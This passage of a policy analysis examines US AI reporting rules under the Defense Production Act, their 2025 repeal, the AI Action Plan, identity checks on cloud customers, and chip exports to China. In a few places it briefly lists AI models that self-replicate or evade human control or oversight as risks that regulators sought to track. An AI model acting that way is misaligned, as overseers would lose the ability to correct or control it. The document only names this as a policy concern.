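Some critics expected higher costs. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argues that companies would need specialised staff and might have to delay products, though she acknowledges dollar figures were "not readily available". BIS may well have underestimated the staff time. Delay seems less likely, because the proposal let a company continue training, and even release its model, while answering questions.

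BIS took comments until 11 October 2024 but did not issue a final rule before the order's repeal.

### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

An executive order can draw only on existing powers, so Biden cited a Korean War-era statute, the Defense Production Act (DPA). Presidents have mostly used it to give government contracts priority under Title I or to pay for extra production under Title III.

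The executive order did not specify which part of the act it relied on, but BIS later cited section 705, in Title VII. That section lets the President require reports from "any person" as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the act. It expressly allows studies of whether American industry can support national defence, and BIS had long used it to survey particular industries.

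BIS therefore had to justify its questions about AI as questions about defence supply. It argued that makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software would need powerful models, that unreliable models could cause fatal accidents, and that the military could not depend on a model that an enemy might disable or manipulate. It also argued that the government had to prepare for adversaries who might use such models to make weapons. BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) likewise presents the proposal as an extension of the agency's defence surveys.

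The requirement was also a safety measure, although this legal argument makes it look more purely about security. Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser on AI, said that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public", according to Mintz's *Biden’s AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones (AI EO January Update)* (2024). A question about self-replication also fits a safety measure better than a check on military supplies.

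Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), raised three objections to the reporting requirement before a House subcommittee in March 2024. He argued that the Defense Production Act (DPA) exists to increase production, while reporting adds none and may discourage it. He also argued that only Congress can make such rules, and that the act is an emergency power and there was no emergency.

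The last of these arguments is the weakest, because the act's stated aims include meeting defence needs "during peacetime". The argument about production is stronger, although the industry studies that section 705 expressly allows do not produce anything either. It is harder to say whether permission to study an industry extends to requiring quarterly reports, with no end date, from companies that may have no government contracts.

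Mehra accepts that section 705 is a plausible basis for the requirement, but argues that the President's discretion covers only what he needs to administer the act, so each demand must be closely connected to defence supply. AI was not in short supply, and in her view the reports seemed intended to prepare for future regulation. She adds that a court might apply the "major questions" doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance.

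In part of her case, Mehra mistakenly links the reporting requirement to vague concerns about bias and ethical development, which come from the order's opening sections. The questions in section 4.2 are about weapons, cyberattacks, theft and self-replication, most of which are much closer to national defence.

Politicians also worried that reporting would turn into licensing. In December 2023, Republican committee chair Cathy McMorris Rodgers warned that the order "moves us into a permission based approval process". Saif Khan of the Commerce Department replied that it was "really just an information gathering exercise", according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). The text supports Khan, since it contains no approval step. Republican Senator Mike Rounds accepted that Biden meant well but wanted Congress to legislate instead. Democrats answered that the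 President had acted because Congress had failed to, as The Washington Times (2024) reported from the March hearing.

R Street Institute's *Broad and Overreaching Reporting Requirements in the White House AI EO* describes a House hearing at which Representative Nancy Mace asked whether Commerce could protect the companies' secrets when hackers had broken into Raimondo's own email account. The DPA generally forbids officials to publish what companies submit, but this does not stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing it. In September 2024, BIS was still asking for advice on how to store the information, which it called "extremely sensitive."

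No court settled the legal dispute. Technology groups threatened to challenge the order, according to NOTUS's *Trump Signs Order Aimed at Giving U.S. Early Access*, but President Trump revoked it first. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, argues that Biden's use of the act set a precedent that makes it harder for a company to claim the act does not apply to AI at all. He also calls Biden's use "far more modest" than the Title I compulsion that the Defense Secretary threatened to use against Anthropic in February 2026.

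### A licence abroad and a report at home

Under Biden, the Commerce Department administered both the chip export controls and the reporting requirement. It could refuse the sale of a single chip to a Chinese buyer, but it could not stop an American company from using 100,000 of them. The maximum penalties under the two sets of rules also differed, and Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) lists those for failing to report.

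| | Selling one H100 to a buyer in China | Training a model above 10^26 operations in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Company's duty | Obtain a licence | Report plans, security and test results |
| Government's power | Refuse, with a presumption of denial | Ask further questions |
| When the company may proceed | After approval | At any time |
| Maximum criminal penalty | 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation | One year in prison or a $10,000 fine |

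Friendly countries also faced stricter limits than American companies. Under the Diffusion rule, Poland would have received a basic allocation of about 50,000 H100s over three years. An American company could have installed twice as many in a single data centre and would only have had to report them.

In July 2024 Thea Kendler, the BIS official who later signed the proposed reporting rule, told the Senate that her agency was "not afraid to take the time we need" over licence applications concerning China. She also said that confidential domestic surveys under the DPA were "informing our use of export controls". Domestic reporting could therefore support export controls as well as safety. Her testimony appears in the Senate Banking Committee's *Advancing National Security Through Export Controls, Investment Security* (2026).

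One defence of this difference is that reporting was a sensible first step. In 2023 the government knew little about unreleased models, and it could hardly write good safety rules without learning what developers were building and how they tested it. Critics such as Mehra also expected regulation to follow, though this alarmed them.

But if a report had revealed a dangerous model, officials would have needed a legal power other than section 4.2 to intervene. BIS wrote that the information would help it decide whether to invest in the defence industry or "counteract the dangerous capabilities identified", but did not explain how it would counteract them. The order also asked how companies protected their model weights but set no minimum standard, whereas the Diffusion rule would have required certain data-centre operators to meet security standards.

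Another defence is that American companies already answer to courts and regulators, while a Chinese developer is largely beyond their reach. The order stated that new technology "does not excuse organizations from their legal obligations". Chilson, though a critic, explained that the FTC can pursue a company for deception if it claims to follow a safety standard and does not, and that courts could treat federal testing standards as the level of care a developer owes to people it might injure.

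These laws give developers a reason to be careful, but they mostly apply after a product has caused harm or a company has misled someone. They do not give a regulator advance notice of a training run or a way to stop it. Compensation is also a poor remedy for the harms the order lists. A developer could not pay for the damage from an engineered pandemic, and a victim might struggle to prove that a particular model had contributed to it.

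A better argument for the difference is that American officials cannot recover a chip once it reaches China, whereas a company in California remains subject to any later law. This justifies checking exports in advance, but not leaving model weights without security rules, because a stolen model is just as hard to recover.

Existing law also explains part of the gap. Congress had passed a licensing statute for exports in 2018 but none for AI training, so the President could not simply copy the export system at home. Mehra adds that courts tend to defer to presidents on foreign affairs and national security, and suggests that a reporting order aimed at foreign threats would have been easier to defend. But legal limits do not explain every choice, since the DPA did not require the government to set a threshold above virtually every model then in use.

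## The 2025 repeal of reporting and the AI Action Plan

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). The new order cancelled 78 of his predecessor's orders and memoranda, and the AI order is the 59th item on its list. Its statement of purpose contains complaints about diversity programmes, immigration, climate policy and inflation, but no specific reason for revoking the AI order.

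Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), which made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Three senior advisers had to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order and identify any actions that hindered this policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed. The order also gave the advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

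The review was necessary because revoking an executive order does not cancel the regulations that agencies have already issued under it. Fortune (2025) reported that Trump also told the White House to rewrite a Biden policy that required agencies to show that their AI tools were not harming the public, or stop using them. The reporting requirement left much less to undo because BIS had sent out one survey and proposed a rule but never finalized it.

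### The proposed rule, the data and the legal power

Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reproduces the agency's list of planned regulations as of September 2025, which still includes the reporting rule, at the final-rule stage. BIS had probably just not removed it yet, as the administration had been attacking the Biden order for months. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the 2026 fiscal year names three upcoming BIS rules as the most important, on AI exports, copper tariffs and drones, and the reporting rule is not among them. It is unclear whether BIS has formally withdrawn the reporting proposal, but a proposed rule is not legally binding.

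Even less is known about the information companies had already submitted. Neither of Trump's orders mentions it, and the confidentiality rules of the Defense Production Act (DPA) did not depend on the Biden order. If BIS kept the information, it describes companies' 2024 training plans and can reveal little about the models of late 2026.

The legal authority for the reports, section 705 of the DPA, survived because an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Both of Trump's orders also include a standard clause preserving the authority that statutes give to agencies. Commerce still lists surveys of the defence industrial base among the work that BIS's regulations provide for. A later president could therefore order similar reports, as long as Congress keeps renewing the act, most of which has an expiry date. Those reports would face the same legal objections that Chilson and Mehra raised,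 because no court has ruled on them.

The emergency power behind the Biden order's provisions on foreign cloud customers also remained in place. In March 2025, Trump told Congress that the national emergency over cyberattacks, declared in 2015, was still in effect.

### Reasons for the repeal

The administration's fullest explanation is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), a fact sheet issued with the second order. It accuses Biden of imposing "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI" and says his requirements would "stifle private sector innovation and threaten American technological leadership". Trump went further in a December 2025 order on state AI laws, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calling the Biden order an "attempt to paralyze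 this industry".

None of these statements mentions the reporting requirement or estimates its cost. BIS had estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year across the whole industry. Even ten times that would be the work of about 25 full-time employees, spread across as many as 15 companies. That is hard to reconcile with the claim of paralysis, though the complaint may have been about the Biden order's many other provisions.

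The AI Action Plan of July 2025 gives a more plausible reason, that the Biden order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". This is a prediction about later rules, and both critics and supporters of reporting expected some. The repeal ended reporting that could have given officials evidence for regulation, but could equally have shown that developers were managing the risks well and that regulation was unnecessary.

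The main argument against the repeal is that voluntary cooperation is a poor substitute for a legal duty. LawAI, a legal research institute, compared the two while the BIS rule was still pending. It wrote that under voluntary commitments, companies need only share "whatever information they want to share, whenever they want to share it". Under the proposed rule, BIS would have chosen the questions, and companies that refused to answer could have faced civil or criminal penalties. The difference matters most when a company has skipped its safety tests or had a model stolen, because it then has the least reason to volunteer the fact.

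Based on the public comments, LawAI also judged that a court challenge was unlikely and that the reporting requirement would last unless the next administration scrapped it. Biden had created the requirement by executive order, so his successor was able to remove it without a vote in Congress.

### What the government could no longer see

After the repeal, the government had no general right to learn about large training runs in advance, or to require reports on security, test results and large computing clusters. BIS had described this information as vital for ensuring that models were safe, reliable and able to withstand cyberattacks.

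Officials could still learn some of this from the building permits and power connections that large data centres need, and from the test results that developers publish for many of their models. But a permit does not show what a company is training, and companies publish results only when they are ready. The government also gave up the reports at an unfortunate time, just as released models began to cross the 10^26 threshold.

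Voluntary testing did not rely on the DPA, and it continued after Commerce renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the institute access to major models before and after release. Officials can learn more about a model from direct testing than from a company's written answers, but testing does not show what the company will train next, and the company decides whether to take part.

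### The Action Plan's measures abroad

The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, includes the text under the title *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations in the plan. They are instructions and suggestions to federal agencies, and most need further rules, money or agreements before they affect companies.

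The plan calls denying adversaries compute a matter of both "geostrategic competition and national security". Its first enforcement proposal is for Commerce and the White House to explore location verification, which uses a chip's features to check that the chip is not in a country of concern.

One method is for a trusted server to send the chip a message and time the reply. Signals travel through fibre-optic cable at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A server in Singapore can therefore test an exporter's claim that its chips are there. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least about 45 milliseconds to reply. A slow reply is weaker evidence, because ordinary network delays can also cause it.

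Location checks would help against smuggling but not against remote access. Interconnect's *Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan* points out that a company could legally install a cluster of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Malaysia and rent it to customers Washington would consider objectionable. The chips would pass every location check, and the plan does not restrict cloud services.

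The plan also calls for Commerce to work with intelligence agencies to find diverted chips. They would watch for new diversion routes and increase inspections in high-risk countries, especially where BIS has no export control officer.

The plan also proposes that Commerce write new controls on the sub-systems of chipmaking machines. The United States and its allies restrict complete machines but leave many of their sub-systems uncontrolled, so a Chinese manufacturer that cannot buy a finished machine may be able to import the parts and build one.

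Such controls work poorly if companies in other countries make the sale instead, which the plan calls "backfill". The plan therefore urges allies to adopt American controls and warns that the United States could cover the products of those that do not under the foreign direct product rule, or impose secondary tariffs, which punish a country for its trade with a third one. The plan favors agreements among small groups of countries over relying solely on the large treaty bodies.

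Together, these measures would make the existing limits harder to evade. But the plan does not specify how powerful a chip China may buy, so officials were free to enforce the controls more strictly while also approving more sales.

### Exporting the full stack

The same plan calls for the government to sell friendly countries more of the American AI "full stack", meaning chips, models, software, applications and technical standards sold together. It argues that refusing to meet foreign demand would be an "unforced error" that sends customers to America's rivals. Trump created an export programme for this purpose by executive order on the day the plan came out. The White House fact sheet for that order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025), lists the January order against Biden's AI policies among the earlier steps.

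Commerce invited groups of companies to submit AI export packages from 1 April 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Department of Commerce seeks AI technology packages for export promotion* (2026). Kim's *US to Seek ‘Full-Stack’ AI Export Package Proposals From April 1* (2026) reports that successful groups may receive priority for government credit and export licence reviews. The licensing system that keeps chips from China thus also became a way to reward favoured exporters.

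This approach differs sharply from the Diffusion rule, which would have capped sales to most friendly countries. Yet the administration was divided over open exports. In March 2026 Commerce withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). A former official told Reuters journalist Freifeld that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration over how to lead in AI and protect national security.

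Freifeld also reported that the Department of Commerce was discussing whether to formalise the approach behind its chip deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both of which had agreed to invest in the United States. In July 2026 the department gave the Emirati government and approved companies there licence-free access to advanced computing items. The case for the change is partly strategic, since a country that builds its data centres with American chips is less likely to depend on Huawei. But the link to investment suggests that commercial aims also mattered, because investing in America does not prevent the misuse of chips in Abu Dhabi.

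### Fewer rules and faster construction at home

The plan's domestic measures begin with deregulation. The White House budget office would work with agencies to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI. The plan also calls for a review of Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigations begun under Biden, to ensure that they do not "unduly burden AI innovation", and for changes to past FTC orders that do.

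The FTC review weakens the argument that developers already answer to regulators and courts. The plan does not remove the agency's power to pursue companies for deception, but it discourages the agency from using that power aggressively against AI companies.

The AI Action Plan also called for federal agencies to consider a state's AI laws when awarding AI-related funds, and to limit the funds if those laws might make them less effective. This puts financial pressure on states with strict rules, although the plan says states should remain free to pass "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive". The December 2025 order went further and set up a process for challenging state laws.

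The plan proposes exempting data centres from some environmental reviews, speeding up their permits under air and water laws, and letting them use federal land. It would extend FAST-41, a process that coordinates federal permits for large projects, to all eligible data centres and their energy supply. The government would therefore make it easier to build large amounts of domestic compute without requiring reports on its use.

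Nearly all the remaining conditions concern security. Data centres should not contain technology from foreign adversaries. Those that serve the military and intelligence agencies should meet new standards for resisting attacks by foreign states. The Defense Department should also reach agreements with cloud companies that guarantee it priority access to compute in a national emergency. These provisions protect the government's use of AI but do not require commercial developers to guard their models better.

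### Evaluation and biosecurity

The plan still addresses AI risks at home. It warns that frontier models may soon create new risks of cyberattack and of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and it recommends that CAISI test models for these dangers together with their developers. It also recommends a research programme on interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs), on control, and on resistance to deliberate attempts to make a model fail. The Biden order addressed these concerns too, and many safety researchers would support the work.

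The plan's reasons for this work are mostly about security. It supports testing American models because their risks are "likely to be a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess", and interpretability research because the military cannot safely rely on systems whose behaviour it cannot predict. The two rationales lead to some of the same tests, since a model that helps someone make a weapon is dangerous whatever the reason for testing it, but they have different implications for what should happen after a bad result. The plan does not require a developer to delay or change a model that does badly, and it leaves the choice between open and closed release "fundamentally up to the developer". It also encourages open models, which nobody can recall once users have downloaded them.

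The plan comes closest to a binding safety rule in its section on biosecurity. Some companies make DNA to order, and a customer could use them to obtain part of a dangerous pathogen. The plan would require every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen each order against the sequences of known threats and verify who is buying. It calls for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Suppliers would also share information about suspicious customers, so that a customer rejected by one could not simply go to another.

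Competition with China does not easily explain this proposal, because it would apply to American laboratories and protect against any malicious buyer. It also goes further in one respect than the Biden reporting requirement, which made companies report what they had found but did not make them adopt a safeguard. The new duties would fall on laboratories and DNA suppliers, though, not on AI developers. These controls could still reduce the danger from AI, because someone with a model's design for a pathogen would need to get the DNA made.

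### Results after one year

The Wilson Center checked the public record up to 27 August 2026. It found that the administration had completed a public output for seven of the 103 recommendations and partly carried out 54. Work was in progress on nine, and the remaining 33 could not be verified. An agency could score well by publishing a document, so these numbers measure activity better than results. For the parts of the plan closest to compute, the record by that summer was as follows:

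| Recommendation | Record by summer 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Exports of the full stack | 78 applications; no package publicly selected | Wilson Center |
| Removal of federal rules | Request for public input in September 2025 | Wilson Center |
| Pressure on states | Process for reviewing state laws, linked to federal grants | Wilson Center |
| Faster permits | Two data-centre projects in FAST-41; no proof of shorter waits | Wilson Center |
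| Federal land | Sites selected; no completed data centre | Wilson Center |
| High-security data centres | Draft technical standard from NIST | Wilson Center |
| Frontier-model evaluation | CAISI evaluations of several models published | Wilson Center |
| DNA-synthesis screening | No new enforcement system or data-sharing scheme made public | Wilson Center |

The biosecurity result is disappointing, since this was the part of the plan that most clearly required a safeguard. A 2024 framework still applies to federally funded research, but it relies on suppliers to attest that they follow the rules, which is the weakness the plan was meant to fix. The evaluation work went better. The Wilson Center lists three published assessments, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, all models from Chinese developers. These show that CAISI can do the testing, but they provide little information about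 the risks of American models.

Progress on the outward measures was also uneven. A July 2026 summary of Commerce's regulatory agenda by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg lists no separate rule on chip location or on chipmaking sub-systems. It does list controls on certain machines that deposit layers of material on chips. BIS had hoped to issue those controls in July 2025, but a year later they were a "long-term action", with nothing expected for at least another 12 months.

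Enforcement received more money, though less than the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted. The *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) requested $106 million and 226 positions to hire more agents and more than double the number of export control officers abroad. BIS received an increase of $44 million, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). In July 2025 the chip-design software company Cadence accepted combined penalties of $140 million over dealings with a Chinese military university. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million, the legal maximum, over unlicensed shipments of chipmaking equipment. Such cases usually take years to build, so the plan had little to do with them.

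In other respects BIS became less strict. Miller & Chevalier describes the agency as "relatively inactive" for most of the 18 months to June 2026, partly because of staff turnover and a government shutdown. BIS added no organisations to the Entity List in the first half of 2026. The firm also says the rule on affiliates of listed companies was suspended because of trade talks with China. That rule would have made it harder for Chinese buyers to obtain chips through subsidiaries, the kind of diversion the Action Plan had promised to stop.

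## Identity checks on foreign customers of cloud computing

Chinese companies that cannot import advanced chips can still rent them. A cloud customer sends its data and software over the internet to chips in someone else's data centre and gets the results back. The customer can train the same model it would have trained on its own machines, without anyone shipping a chip to China.

The Wall Street Journal described such a case in November 2025. INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai, had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Jakarta. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought the servers, and exporters did not then need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia. At roughly 36,000 TPP per chip, the cluster had about 83 million TPP. That is seven times the amount a foreign data centre can now provide to Chinese companies before its chip suppliers need a licence. BIS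 did not set that limit until November 2026.

Earlier efforts to address rented computing focused on identifying customers. A know-your-customer rule for cloud computing requires providers to verify their customers' identities, as banks already do.

### From hackers to AI models

On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, Trump signed Executive Order 13984, the first attempt to require identity checks on foreign cloud customers. The order was aimed at foreign hackers and had nothing to do with AI. Hackers could rent American servers, launch attacks from them, and move to new ones before investigators obtained any records. O'Brien (2021), then National Security Advisor, said the order closed a "longstanding, critical, security loophole".

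The order told the Commerce Department to propose rules within 180 days that would make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers. It relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets the President regulate foreign transactions during a declared emergency. Commerce asked for public comments in September 2021 but missed the deadline for a proposal by about two and a half years.

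By then, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had also told Commerce to make cloud companies report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The companies also had to ensure that foreign resellers of their services checked customers' identities and reported training runs.

Commerce was to decide which models the order covered. Until it did, a model counted only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second. This was narrower than the test for American developers, who had to report any model above 10^26 operations. A foreign customer could have passed 10^26 operations in two months on 50,000 H100s without triggering a report, because the cluster would have been too small.

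### The January 2024 proposal

Commerce combined the two orders in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on 29 January. A French developer that rented 110,000 H100s in Virginia for a month would pass both thresholds.

The cloud company would first need a written identification programme. Before opening the account, it would have to collect the developer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. It would also need the names of the developer's "beneficial owners", meaning anyone who held at least 25 per cent of the developer or exercised substantial control over it. The 2021 order had also called for national identification numbers, but Commerce dropped them as too burdensome.

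Next, the provider would decide whether the customer was foreign. The proposal used the same broad definition of an American as the later reporting proposal for developers, so anyone in the United States counted as American. This would include a Chinese engineer renting chips for personal use in Boston, although showing controlled chip designs to the same engineer could be an export to China. An American company with a foreign beneficial owner would still have to go through the identity checks.

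The provider would then verify the identities of the French developer and its foreign owners, using documents, other methods or both, until it had a "reasonable belief" about who they were. Its programme would have to specify when it would refuse, restrict or close the account if it could not verify them. It would keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used.

Finally, the provider would have 15 days to report the training run to Commerce. The report would identify the customer and give the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, and the type of chip. It would also describe any serious security breaches in the past four years and how the developer protected its model weights. It would not have to include safety test results.

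The reporting duty also covered less obvious cases. The proposal's examples include an American company that invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in cloud credits, and a training run that starts below the technical limits but grows beyond them. Providers with strong programmes against abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks, but not from reporting AI training.

If a Californian developer rented the same chips for the same job, the provider would have much less to do:

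| Provider's duty | French developer | Californian developer with American owners |
|---|---|---|
| Establish whether the customer is American | Yes | Yes |
| Verify identity | Yes | Only enough to support the claim to be American |
| Keep verification records for two years | Yes | No |
| Report a large training run | Within 15 days | No |

In 2024 the Californian developer would itself have had to report the run. Since that duty was repealed, no general federal rule has required the developer or its cloud company to report it.

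The penalties differed too. Commerce proposed to enforce the cloud rule through IEEPA, under which a wilful violation can bring 20 years in prison, while an American developer that hid its own training run faced at most one year. Commerce could also have banned or restricted accounts for a particular foreign customer, or for all customers in a country, if it found that they used American cloud services for cyberattacks, but not solely because they did a large training run.

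The proposal would not have affected INF Tech's arrangement in Jakarta. It covered American providers and foreign resellers of their services, but Indosat was a foreign company that owned its servers. Even foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies did not count as American providers.

### Status in late 2026

The Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a final rule. The AGORA entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a March 2025 copy of the document, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted. It is unclear whether the department has formally withdrawn the proposal.

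Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 removed the instruction to collect reports on AI training, but Executive Order 13984, the basis for the proposed identity checks, remains in effect. President Biden's January 2025 message to Congress, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 119-13*, lists it among the orders behind the cyber emergency, an emergency Trump extended that March. Commerce could therefore still finalize the identity checks under Executive Order 13984, nearly six years after Trump signed it.

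### The May 2025 guidance

When Commerce announced the end of the AI Diffusion rule on 13 May 2025, it also issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The statement applied existing export controls to companies that help train AI models for organisations headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country.

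It describes three activities that may need a licence: exporting chips to a foreign cloud company that will train models for such an organisation, transferring chips already abroad to a new user for that purpose, and supporting the training as an American, for example by providing a service. The third could apply to a cloud company whose chips never leave the United States.

In each case, a company needs a licence only if it knows that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and companies may not "self-blind" by avoiding the facts. But a provider that reasonably believed a Chinese customer was training a shopping assistant would not need a licence under this guidance. The guidance also applies only to training, so it does not cover a military customer that rents chips to run a finished model.

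BIS also warned that it could put a foreign company on the Entity List for training models that might support these uses, even without proving a violation. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* notes that the guidance is not a regulation but raises expectations of how carefully companies will investigate. Cautious providers may have begun checking customers as a result, but they had no duty to verify every foreign customer or report large training runs.

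### The Remote Access Security Act

Export law covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would add remote access as a fourth category. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network from another location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

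In the House debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the bill's Republican sponsor, Mike Lawler, said that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items". Democrat Gabe Amo said more cautiously that the law does not "explicitly" cover remote access, which is consistent with BIS's claim in November 2026 that it could already regulate some of it. The bill would make that authority much clearer and would also cover chips inside the United States, which a rule about exporting chips to foreign data centres does not.

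The bill gives BIS the power to regulate remote access and requires Commerce to keep two congressional committees informed about planned rules. It sets no deadline for writing any, so its text does not go as far as Amo's statement that it "demands that the administration act". It also does not require identity checks, although a provider could hardly comply with a licence requirement for foreign customers without knowing who they were.

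The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 51 to 0. The full House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, and all 22 votes against came from Republicans, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026). Republican Senator David McCormick had introduced a Senate version on 17 December 2025, and it went to the Banking Committee, according to wtfvote.us' *Remote Access Security Act*. Faisal reports that in December 2026 congressional leaders were preparing to include remote-access language in the annual defence bill.

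### Checking every large customer

A cloud company could instead check customers according to how much computing power they rent. Egan and Heim proposed this before the Commerce proposal, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). The government would set a compute threshold high enough to exclude developers not working at the frontier, and adjust it over time. Providers would keep records on customers above the threshold and report high-risk ones. The government would also need the expertise to design and enforce the scheme with industry, and would have to persuade other countries to adopt similar rules.

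The Commerce proposal required identity checks on a foreign student renting a single small server, but if an American company rented 100,000 chips, the provider only had to confirm that it was American.

This difference affects the privacy objection. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, had "grave concerns" about how the Commerce proposal would affect people who value the security of their personal data. *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* (2021), an alert from the law firm Wiley, had already warned that identity checks could expand the government's ability to track internet users. These are serious objections to a rule that covers ordinary customers, but they are much weaker against one with a high compute threshold. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million hours of H100 time at 40 per cent utilisation.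 At $2 an hour, the run would cost $140 million, and a provider probably knows a good deal about any customer that spends so much.

Costs also depend on how many customers a rule covers. Commerce put the annual cost of its proposal at between $270,672 and $171.7 million. For the high figure, it assumed the rule would affect 1,837 companies, including every telecommunications reseller in the country, though it thought most of those resellers did not resell cloud services. But it also assumed that each company would open at most 1,000 new foreign accounts a year, which seems low for the four providers that dominate the market. At the department's estimate of $39 per check, a provider opening 100,000 foreign accounts a year would spend $3.9 million, far more than it would cost to check a few dozen very large customers.

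Evasion is the hardest problem. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the think tank ITIF supported the aim of stopping foreign hackers but thought the proposed measures would be ineffective. Some earlier commenters had said that skilled attackers would get around identity checks. A foreign developer could set up an American shell company and name an American as its owner. It could also divide ownership among five people with 20 per cent each, although anyone with substantial control would still count as an owner.

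A rule based on size removes the advantage of pretending to be American, because an American shell company would face the same checks. Customers could still try to stay below the threshold by splitting a job across several accounts or providers. Splitting a large training run would be difficult because the chips must exchange data quickly, but it would be easier to split the work of running a finished model.

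Neither approach stops a customer from going to a foreign provider. Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported the identity checks but wanted Commerce to delay the AI training reports until allies had adopted matching rules. Waiting for allies makes sense for a rule meant to track foreign developers, who can easily choose a provider in another country, but the argument is less persuasive for a rule covering American developers, many of whom depend on American data centres.

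### Legal authority or purpose

The cloud proposal focuses on foreign customers largely because of its legal basis. IEEPA applies to transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest, and to threats that come largely from abroad. It would not normally cover a rental agreement between two American companies, so Commerce could not simply extend the identity checks to everyone.

For the training reports, officials could arguably have used the Defense Production Act instead, which was also the basis for questioning American developers. The act applies to "any person", so they could have asked cloud companies to name every customer training a model above 10^26 operations. A court might have rejected this, but BIS was already making a similar argument for developers' reports.

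Checking only foreign customers was sensible for the original purpose of countering hackers abroad, because American investigators can more easily question a suspect in the United States, but it fits AI training less well. The proposal treated French and Chinese developers alike, which is odd for a measure against rivals. Its definition of dangerous models also included those able to evade human control, a risk that does not depend on the customer's nationality.

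Congress has more freedom than Commerce because it could pass a law that also covers American customers. The House chose to amend an export-control statute instead, which may have been the easiest bill to pass. But the debate suggests that members also saw the problem as a foreign one. Republican Michael Baumgartner said the bill could prevent, for example, the training of "systems that evade human oversight", and none of the four members who spoke proposed checking American customers who train such systems.

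## The partial reopening of chip sales to China

On 15 January 2026, three days after the House voted to regulate Chinese companies' remote access to chips, a BIS rule made it easier for those companies to buy some chips. It was the largest step in a loosening of export controls that had begun six months earlier with Nvidia's H20, a much weaker chip.

### The H20 and the 15 per cent share

Nvidia sold the H20 in China without a licence until April 2025, when BIS told the company that it needed one. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the speed of the H20's memory or of its links to other chips, and that officials had justified it by the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement therefore addressed two strengths of the H20 that TPP does not measure. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock and materials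 it could no longer use.

The administration reversed its position after three months. On 14 July, Nvidia announced that officials had assured it that they would grant licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. He also argued that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

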